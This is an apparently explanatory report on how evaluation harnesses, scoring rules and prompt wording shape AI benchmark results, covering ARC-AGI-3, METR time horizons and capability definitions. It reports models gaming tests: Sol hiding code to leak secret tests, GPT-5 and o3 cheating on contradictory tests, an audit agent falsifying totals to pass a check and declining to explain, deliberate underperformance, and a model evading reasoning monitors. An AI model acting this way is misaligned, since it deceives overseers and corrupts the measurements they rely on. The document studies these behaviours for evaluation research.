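The most common problem was that a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket of paint and dip it to copy a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth action and the key that poured the paint by its sixth. It never combined these findings into a strategy, and it scored 0%.

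The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. In a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This resembles the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one, although here the familiar idea was wrong from the start.

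A model could also finish a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be solved despite the error. On the second level, where the player has to push shapes into matching outlines, the same assumption led it to click on each target in turn, and it never recovered. A tester who looked only at the first level would have wrongly concluded that the model understood the game.

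ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but rarely turned it into a plan. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little less direct, because the model did not return its reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that asked for more explicit descriptions, which may have changed how it played.

Both models played in a harness that limited what they could retain between turns. ARC Prize described the failures as weaknesses of the models, but losing its reasoning after each move would also make it hard for a model to combine two discoveries, and might well make it drift from one theory to another. Two months later, OpenAI found a similar problem with its newer model.

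### Losing the thread between turns

GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in 2026, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished much longer commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that it spent a long time on every action and made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and insights behind them. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 40 frames. On a long level, it would lose the early experiments from which it had learned what the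 keys did.

OpenAI replaced these rules with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many tokens. It also thought for less time before each action, which OpenAI attributes to the model no longer having to reinterpret the game every turn.

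The company that ran the study has an interest in a higher score, and the study covers only the public games. But ARC Prize found an even larger difference in its own tests of OpenAI's next model.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

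ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts. The table also gives the cost of each full test, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
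| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort affected scores greatly in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, and Astra used 49% fewer tokens there on the games it solved in both setups. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% probably means little.

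With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they became able to win. It now thinks the pattern is closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

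Many news reports soon compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### The notation Astra invented

Astra's notes in the Standard harness are the best evidence of how it represented the games. It could have described each screen in sentences, but it developed a shorthand instead. ARC Prize gives examples from two games:

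| Part of a note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far a part has turned, and the lengths of the mechanisms |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan of three changes, in order |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Where to click to operate each control |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, and the player's position, load and direction |

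The first three notes come from a game called s5i5, and the numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 in them appear to stand for colours. Astra treated all the cells of one colour as a mechanism with a length, rather than listing the cells, and planned changes to those lengths. This reduced a screen of 4,096 cells to a handful of values, somewhat as a chess master groups pieces into chunks, though Astra made up its units during the game.

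These notes are better evidence than a model's reports about itself usually are, because the harness deletes Astra's private reasoning and the notes are much of the information it has at the next turn. A tester could check how far Astra relies on them by changing one, such as the recorded position of a control. If Astra then clicked in the wrong place, it must have been using the note. If it clicked in the right place, it had probably found the control again from the screen.

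ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote four programs, one each to find paths, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. These programs are another form of the same working account. Because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

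### A lost theory or a lost record

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% could have two causes. One is that the model loses its own conclusions about the game. As it plays, it works out which object it controls, what each key does and what the goal seems to be. The Standard harness deletes any of these conclusions that exist only in private reasoning, so the model may have to rebuild its task representation every turn. The other possible cause is that the model can no longer see what happened earlier. A complete record of the frames and moves would restore the score if this were the only problem, but if the lost conclusions matter more, the model would still struggle because it would have to interpret the record again.

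The effort levels in the Standard harness fit the first explanation fairly well. A model that has to work out the game afresh on every turn should benefit from more reasoning, and Astra generally did. However, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning and only 17.5% at low effort. A model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do a little thinking in private, which the harness then deletes. ARC Prize offers no explanation, and a single run could be misleading, but a gap of almost 18 points over 55 games is large.

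Results from the Tower of Hanoi also lend some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 kept returning to earlier positions although they could see every move they had made, so a full record of moves does not guarantee that a model will keep track of where it is in the puzzle.

The same row of the table also supports the second explanation. If setting the effort to none turns private reasoning off, the adapter had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet it raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. That improvement would have to come mostly from compaction, which keeps information about the early part of the game that the official harness, at least as OpenAI described it in July, would have dropped. But summarising a conversation also involves interpreting it, so compaction may preserve the model's theory of the game along with the facts. In that case, the result would not favour either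 explanation.

Both kinds of loss probably matter, and the published scores can't divide the effect between them. OpenAI says that retained reasoning helped first and compaction then added a further improvement, but it gives a score only for the two together. Testers could get much further with four conditions:

| What the model keeps | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Recent frames and moves only | Neither kind of memory was the main problem |
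| All frames and moves, but no reasoning | The harness had mainly removed the record |
| Recent frames and moves, with all its reasoning | The harness had mainly removed the model's account |
| All frames and moves, with all its reasoning | A comparison for the other three |

A full record of a long game may not fit in a model's context, so the test would need short levels. The testers would also have to repeat the comparison with the visible notes blocked, because a model like Astra can write its account there. In the current Standard harness, a score depends partly on whether a model takes good notes unprompted. That is a useful skill, but a model may be able to learn a new game without it.

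### A plain interface or the developer's settings

ARC Prize kept the official harness simple because it wants to measure how a model copes with a game that nobody prepared it for, and a harness can contain much of its designers' own understanding. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future general intelligence should not need outside help designed for a particular task. Using the same prompt and interface for every model also makes scores easier to compare, so official runs gave models no extra tools.

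It supports this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the rest. Opus 4.6's jump from 0% to 97.1% comes from this experiment. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to new ones. The example does not quite support this, because neither game was among the three. The harness helped with one unfamiliar game and not with another, which is a good reason for caution but not proof that harnesses fail to generalise.

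OpenAI objects that the plain interface is itself unusual for its models. OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning through a long conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex run them that way. It recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction, which it says best match real use. These settings contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize's argument against handmade strategies applies much less to them. ARC Prize had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would become part of the models' own interfaces.

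The comparison with people is also a reason not to delete the reasoning. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for humans and AI systems, so that neither has an advantage. The human testers had no notebook, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next. However, outsiders can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. They can study Astra's shorthand because the Standard harness made Astra write its notes in visible text.

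ARC Prize now publishes both results under separate labels. It says the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well each model does with the features its developer built for it. Results from these games are not enough to decide whether evaluations in general should use a common interface or the one that suits each model best.

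Few comparable scores have appeared since September. Banwait lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 54.8% on the public games and several other systems at between 95% and 100%, though most of those higher scores were reported by the systems' own developers. One entry lists GPT-5.5 at 99.99%, but TNW found that figure in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, so it is probably Astra's score.

Scores on the public games are also hard to compare with scores on the semi-private ones. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as materially easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which fits the earlier description.

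## How a model reads its assignment: solving the task or satisfying the scorer

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the goal. Most other tests state the goal in the prompt, but a model can still aim at something else. Suppose a tester asks for a function that sorts lists, then checks it on five lists stored in a file. A model could write a sorting function, or it could read the file and write code that returns the right answers only for those five lists. It may understand sorting, the programming language and the files equally well in both cases, but in the first it is trying to sort lists, and in the second it is trying to get the checker to report a pass.

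When a model gets a high score by exploiting the checker, researchers call it reward hacking or cheating. The tester then has to decide what the run shows about the model's ability, and that decision can greatly change the result.

### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability at software work by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure.

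METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes an expert, mostly by paying people to do it. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success and β controls how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

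### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

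| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is as high as 11,400 hours, or almost six years of full-time work. Even the standard figure depends on METR catching the cheating, since a cheating run that it misses counts as a success. The standard figure's interval is also wider than is usual for time horizons. In a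 note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction.

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 8-hour tasks and ten at 32-hour tasks:

| Outcome | 8-hour tasks | 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 6 | 1 |
| Cheating | 2 | 6 |
| Honest failure | 2 | 3 |

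If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 60% and 10%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If the cheating runs are excluded, the rates are 75% (6 of 8) and 25% (1 of 4), and the crossing is at 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 80% and 70%, and the curve is so flat that it doesn't fall to 50% until about 280 hours, nearly nine times the length of the longest task.

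Each scoring rule defines the task differently. If cheating counts as failure, the task is to solve the problem by permitted means. The score then measures performance under those instructions and may understate competence, because Sol might have been able to solve a task honestly even though it took a hidden answer.

Counting cheating as success assumes that the task was to get the checker to accept the answer. But the horizon is based on how long people took to do the work. If the goal is only to pass the checker, a task that takes people 20 hours but has an exploit that takes ten minutes to find is a ten-minute task, and it should not count as evidence of a long horizon.

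Discarding the cheating runs treats them as if the model had never attempted the assigned task. That would be fair if cheating were unrelated to how difficult the model found the task. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes many that would otherwise have failed, so the estimated horizon is too long.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend, which led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

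### The prisoner's dilemma under other names

METR also believes that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. A small experiment with a famous game shows that wording can change how a model reads its assignment even when there is no checker to exploit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo play a repeated version with the usual prison sentences, and again with the sentences for the two actions swapped. The table gives the player's own sentence:

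| Game and choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, cooperate | 1 year | 5 years |
| Standard, defect | 0 years | 3 years |
| Flipped, cooperate | 3 years | 0 years |
| Flipped, defect | 5 years | 1 year |

The two games differ only in their labels, because "defect" in the flipped game does what "cooperate" does in the standard one. A player with a settled strategy should therefore change her answer when the labels change.

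Ong used three phrasings. One named the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the two actions. The neutral one described a competition in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars. Each condition had 20 runs. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or Y, in the first round of the standard and flipped games, in that order:

| Model | Named | Not named | Neutral |
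|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% / 0% | 0% / 35% | 5% / 100% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 70% | 25% / 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 11% / 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answer only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model ever changed its answer. "Cooperate" can be a reasonable choice in the flipped game, since it gives the player a shorter sentence whatever the other one does. But choosing it in both games is inconsistent, because it is the generous move in the standard game and the selfish move in the flipped one. In their written reasoning, both models appealed to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the standard game that begins by cooperating, without adjusting it to the new rules, which may explain why their answers stayed the same.

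Leaving out the game's name did not always help, because GPT-4o could recognise the game from its description. In one published extract, it gave the flipped prison sentences correctly when both players made the same choice, but reverted to the standard ones when their choices differed. Ong attributes GPT-4o's decision to cooperate to this mistake. But under the misread rules, defecting was better whatever the other player did, so the decision was inconsistent with GPT-4o's own reading of the rules.

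The neutral phrasing made both models respond much more to the payoffs, except that GPT-4o without reasoning chose the equivalent of "defect" in 70% of flipped games with or without the story. The neutral version also changed several things at once, including replacing prison years with dollars, so we can't tell from the experiment which words mattered. Ong did not test any reasoning models.

GPT-4o also described Y as cooperation in the flipped neutral game, which Ong treats as a remaining trace of its presumptions. It could equally be a good sign, because Y was the cooperative move and GPT-4o had worked this out from the payoffs without the usual labels.

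A label can mislead a newer model too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to identify a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the answers were labeled as coming from a community-college biology final, while a neutral label had no such effect. But the label may have seemed like real evidence of the writers' ages, so using it was not clearly unreasonable.

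### Telling a model what the result is for

A prompt can also tell a model what will happen as a result of a test. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that judge other models' answers. Three judge models labeled the same 1,520 answers, ranging from safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe under four different prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt did not mention any consequences. The other three each added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

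The largest change came on 150 subtly harmful answers. DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. For the other two judges, the rate was 38.7% under the baseline prompt and fell by 4.0 to 7.3 points, depending on the prompt.

The judges may still have been as good at telling safe answers from harmful ones. With the retraining prompt, Qwen2.5-72B labelled fewer subtly harmful answers unsafe (32.7% instead of 38.7%), but it also raised fewer false alarms about good answers (7.3% instead of 10.0%). A common measure of discrimination is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts each rate into a distance on a normal curve. Qwen's d′ was about 1.0 under both prompts, so it seems to have had a higher threshold for calling an answer unsafe, with the same ability to discriminate. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, d′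 fell from 0.88 to 0.67 under the release prompt, but with so few answers the drop could be due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the shifts to the stated consequences. But they expected the prospect of release to make the judges stricter, and it made them more lenient, as the threats did. The same pattern would appear if almost any extra sentence made these judges more lenient. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about where the verdicts will be stored, would help to separate these explanations. Overall, the rate fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this count includes refusals that a judge had never labelled unsafe, where the rate could not fall.

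Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, told models what their own scores would trigger. The control text said that poor results would lead to unlearning, which means removing a capability by further training. A plain alternative said that accuracy above 50% would lead to it. A third text was tuned to lower the scores. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (maths) and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

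| Model and test | Control | Plain statement | Tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, maths | 94.7% | 94.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, programming | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 93.2% | 93.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 96.0% | 93.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

A plain statement of the test's purpose hardly changed these older models' scores. The tuned text shows how far a score can fall with the same questions and model, but it contained much more than a statement of purpose.

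Other evidence suggests that the effect varies. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), wording about incentives changed the kinds of errors GPT-OSS-20B made more than it changed overall accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well 35 open models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. Telling the models directly that they were being tested made 21 of them worse at this and 14 better.

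### A misread goal or an ignored one

Two models might both write code that returns stored answers instead of sorting a list. One interprets the task as passing the checker, while the other correctly interprets it as a request for a sorting function but returns stored answers anyway. Their code and scores could be identical, but a clearer prompt might fix the problem in the first model and not in the second.

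Changing the instructions is therefore a natural test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by violating the specification. In one set, the tests require two different results from the same call. With either of two loosely worded prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of these tasks. With the strictest prompt, which told them to stop and report any faulty test, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's fell to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks, so a tester who looked only at those scores would not see how much the wording affected cheating.

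GPT-5's improvement is consistent with it having misread the goal, especially since the loosest prompt told models to "pass all tests". But a model that knew the tester's intention and ignored it might also obey a firmer instruction. The strict prompt also gave the models an alternative to cheating. On harder tasks involving several files, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, but only 9% when it could end the run by flagging the task for a human. Some of its cheating may have occurred because the harness kept prompting it for another submission.

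Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. If Sol behaves similarly, it cheated on many tasks it was struggling with, and METR's 71-hour figure is probably too high.

If a model cheats despite instructions not to, it is less likely to have misunderstood the goal. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task on which o3 cheated in most runs even when instructed not to. Still, a model may overlook an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. METR left one task out of its count because it could not tell whether models had broken a rule deliberately or forgotten it.

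After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR also asked it whether the plan followed the user's intentions. On one task, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it had considered the user's intentions while making the plan, because the question draws attention to them.

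A follow-up answer can also leave it unclear how a model read its assignment when the assignment was ambiguous. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to audit financial transactions and get its report past a checking script. When the script flagged the report for containing too few anomalies, the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment and changed the reported total by hand. Asked afterwards what its task had been, it said that it had to run the audit and make sure the report passed the check. That is a fair summary of the prompt, which said "We need a successful validation to close out the quarter", although an honest auditor would not have read the prompt that way. The agent refused to say how it had done the task.

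Reasoning records can provide better evidence because the model writes them before it acts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes records in which models state the rules of a game, reject the legitimate options and then cheat. A model that does this is unlikely to have misunderstood the rules. The study also treats repeated cheating as a sign of intent, but this is weaker evidence. Repetition rules out a random slip, but a model that has misunderstood a rule will also break it repeatedly.

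A reasoning record that doesn't mention something in the prompt is much weaker evidence than one that does. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a keyword search of 4,560 reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1-32B found no mention of the consequences described in the prompt. The description may have affected the model's verdicts without appearing in its reasoning, or the search may have missed an indirect reference. Records may also become less useful as models improve. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found its newer model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

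OpenAI describes a more direct approach on its alignment blog: train two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that imply opposite things about what the grader prefers, then give both copies the same task. Making claims about the grader in a prompt can't reliably measure how much a model cares about the grader, because the model may not believe them. If the trained copies' answers follow the supposed preferences, the model is responding to the grader as well as to the user. A tester could then ask each copy, in a separate session, what the user wanted. If both described the request correctly, a misreading would be unlikely to explain their different answers, at least for those trained copies.

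## Must an evaluation fix the representation in advance?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Whether a tester should have chosen one harness beforehand depends on what she means by saying that a model can do something.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin draw on a long philosophical debate about human abilities in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). The simplest view, which they think most AI researchers hold, is that a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of conditions. They argue that this view counts too many things as capabilities. If a user tells a model to output 57 in reply to any question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the correct answer every time. Its answer is no evidence that it can add, because it is following the user's instruction.

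Their own definition says that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do that task. A model tries to add, in this sense, if adding best explains its output; they don't mean anything like human effort. A tester can check this by changing the prompt in two ways. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model that outputs 57 on command fails the first check because its answer stays the same.

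Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything around that function as conditions, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples, the way software splits the text into tokens, and the harness. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, a tester may as well count it as part of the model, and a very elaborate harness may amount to a new model. On this view, the given representation is one of the conditions, so a change of notation can alter a model's performance without changing its capability.

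That works well for addition, but number scrabble is a harder case. A model that receives the magic square with the rules still has to try to win, so the square is one of the test conditions if the capability is winning the game. But if the capability is finding a good representation, the square is the answer. The representation is therefore a condition of the test for most capabilities, and part of the capability itself when the claim is about finding a representation. The tester has to state the claim before anyone can judge whether a prompt let the model show an ability or did the task for it.

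The check for trying also has a weakness. A model may understand a question but still change its answer when the wording changes. The check then classifies its output as something other than an attempt, and Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards it. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. When the tester rewords them, it repeats 60 of its correct answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and changes the other 30. If she discards those 30, its success rate rises from 75% to 86% (60 of 70), and the figure no longer reflects the model's sensitivity to wording. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs similarly lengthened its time horizon.

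Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a result when few attempts remain after some are discarded, and they accept that testers may sometimes have to look inside the model to see what it is doing. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the share of discarded answers next to the score.

### Three claims from the same scores

People who agree about what a capability is can still draw different conclusions from the same results, because a score can support at least three claims:

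- The model succeeds under some representation.
- The model succeeds under every reasonable representation.
- The model succeeds under the representations it will meet in use.

Harding and Sharadin's definition concerns the first claim. They call an ability of the third kind "deployment-specific". For example, a model behind a perfect content filter may still be able to write hate speech, but the product that contains both the model and the filter can't.

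The three claims can rank two models differently. This invented table gives the percentage of problems that each model solves when a tester presents the same problems in three forms:

| Form | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 95% | 75% |
| Story | 60% | 70% |
| Table of figures | 40% | 65% |

Model A is better on the first claim because its best score is 95% and Model B's is 75%. B is better on the second because its lowest score is 65% and A's is 40%. On the third, the ranking depends on who is using the model. In an engineering office where 80% of the problems arrive as equations, 10% as stories and 10% as tables, A would solve 86% and B 73.5%. At a help desk where the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, A would solve 59% and B 69%.

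Let S(m, r) be the score of model m in form r, and let w(r) be the share of real problems that take that form. Across all forms, the first claim depends on the largest S(m, r), the second on the smallest, and the third on the sum of w(r) × S(m, r).

The lowest score makes the second claim look stronger than it is. B scores at least 65% in every form, but it may solve different problems in each. The share of problems it solves in all three forms could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, so the tester needs results for each problem as well as the averages.

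The meaning of "reasonable" in the second claim is also open to dispute. Some of the logic-circuit notations left out information that a solver needed, so they shouldn't count as reasonable. Harding and Sharadin consider only changes that a model could encounter in deployment, which brings the second claim close to the third. A tester who wants to make a broader claim has to list the forms she considers reasonable. Listing them before the test prevents her from quietly dropping the ones that give awkward results.

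### Four ways to set the representation

The simplest policy is to give every model a common interface, with the same prompts, tools and memory. This takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and keeps out hints written for one particular model. Liang and colleagues chose fixed prompts for HELM, a large framework for comparing language models. According to Harding and Sharadin, Liang's team knew that tailoring prompts to each model could raise scores and perhaps change the ranking, but they regarded prompts as part of the user's behaviour and hoped that future models would all work well with the same ones.

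The main objection is that the same interface can limit one model's performance more than another's. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored far higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the benchmark's standard harness. Results from a common interface can support the third claim well if people will use the models through that interface, but they are weak evidence for the first because the interface may have caused a low score.

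A second policy, which Harding and Sharadin prefer for comparing capabilities, is to use the best interface for each system. An example from *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) shows the appeal. A dog given a written intelligence test would score zero, partly because it can't read. The dog's score is no evidence about its intelligence, even though the test may measure intelligence well in people.

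This policy makes the score depend on how hard someone looked for a good interface. A developer may spend months tuning the setup for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, and the gap between their scores will then partly reflect the tuning. Testers can give each model the same budget of prompts, hours and computing power, but a developer that trained its model to work in a particular harness still starts with an advantage.

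Another risk is that the best interface contains the answer. To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin rely on their check for whether the model is trying, but the check works only if the tester changes the right part of the prompt. Suppose software adds a hint to every question, so that a prompt reads "23 + 34 = 57. What is 23 + 34?" If the tester changes 23 to 24 and the software updates the hint, a model that only copies will look like one that adds. To detect copying, the tester has to change the question and leave the old hint in place.

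Under a third policy, the tester samples from a family of equivalent forms and reports the distribution of scores. In the invented table, A ranges from 40% to 95% and B from 65% to 75%, so A depends more on how the problem is presented. This policy would also make it harder for developers to tune a model to one known template.

The statistical method that NIST has published for measuring uncertainty, a generalised linear mixed model, could be extended to separate the sources of this variation. One could write the log-odds that model m solves question i in form r as

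a(m) + q(i) + f(r) + g(m, r)

where a(m) is the model's general level, q(i) is how easy the question is, f(r) is how easy the form is for all models, and g(m, r) is how well the form suits this particular model. If the g terms are close to zero, one form will rank the models about as well as 20. If they are large, the ranking depends partly on which form the tester happened to use.

The third policy takes more compute, since every extra form means another run, and it works only if the forms are equivalent. The average also depends on which forms are included, so a family full of notations that nobody uses will give a figure of little practical interest. The best and worst scores depend on the number of forms, as they did with reworded benchmark questions, so it is better to report a fixed range, such as the middle 80% of the scores.

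The fourth policy lets the model choose the representation. The tester states the task once, and the model can rewrite it, draw a diagram or write a program. The evaluation then also measures how well the model chooses, which the other policies mostly leave out. This ability is useful because real problems often arrive in an inconvenient form. The policy could also change the ranking at the help desk. If A turned every story and table into an equation, got a fifth of the conversions wrong and solved 95% of the rest, it would solve 76% of the stories and tables and about 80% of all the problems. If B converted nothing, it would still solve 69%.

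When the model chooses the form of the task, it may fail because it chose a bad form or because it worked badly in a good one. To tell which, the tester also has to run the model in the forms the model did not choose. The difference between the model's score in its best form and its score in the chosen form then measures how much the choice lowered its score.

Even when a model can choose its own representation, the tester still has to state the task in some form, and the model may be better at converting stories than tables into the form it chooses. A model with tools may also choose a form that avoids the ability under test, as when it writes a short program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of working through the moves.

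### Tests for dangerous capabilities

To judge whether a model can help someone design a pathogen or break into a network, testers need to know whether it can succeed in at least one form of the task. Attackers can choose their own wording and tools, try as often as they like, and share a prompt that works, so a model may be dangerous even if it fails in 99 forms out of 100. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities, with methods ranging from carefully written prompts to external tools, so that testers don't underestimate what people could use the model to do. Harding and Sharadin add that reliability matters less for harmful capabilities, since a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be cause for concern.

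Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on people's preferences usually leaves its harmful abilities intact but makes it less likely to try to use them. They point out that unusual prompts can bypass the training and that a little further training can undo it. If a model scores 0% because it refused every request, the score is therefore no evidence that it lacks the ability. The refusal rate is still worth reporting because it affects how much harm the released product is likely to do.

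One clear success, repeated on new tasks, is enough to establish that a model succeeds under some representation, but no number of failures can prove that it succeeds under none. For example, *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models with hidden capabilities that a password reveals, then used them to compare elicitation techniques. If such a password were eight random lowercase letters, a tester guessing among the about 209 billion possibilities would almost certainly not find it. Ordinary models may have no password, but the paper notes that people have found latent capabilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

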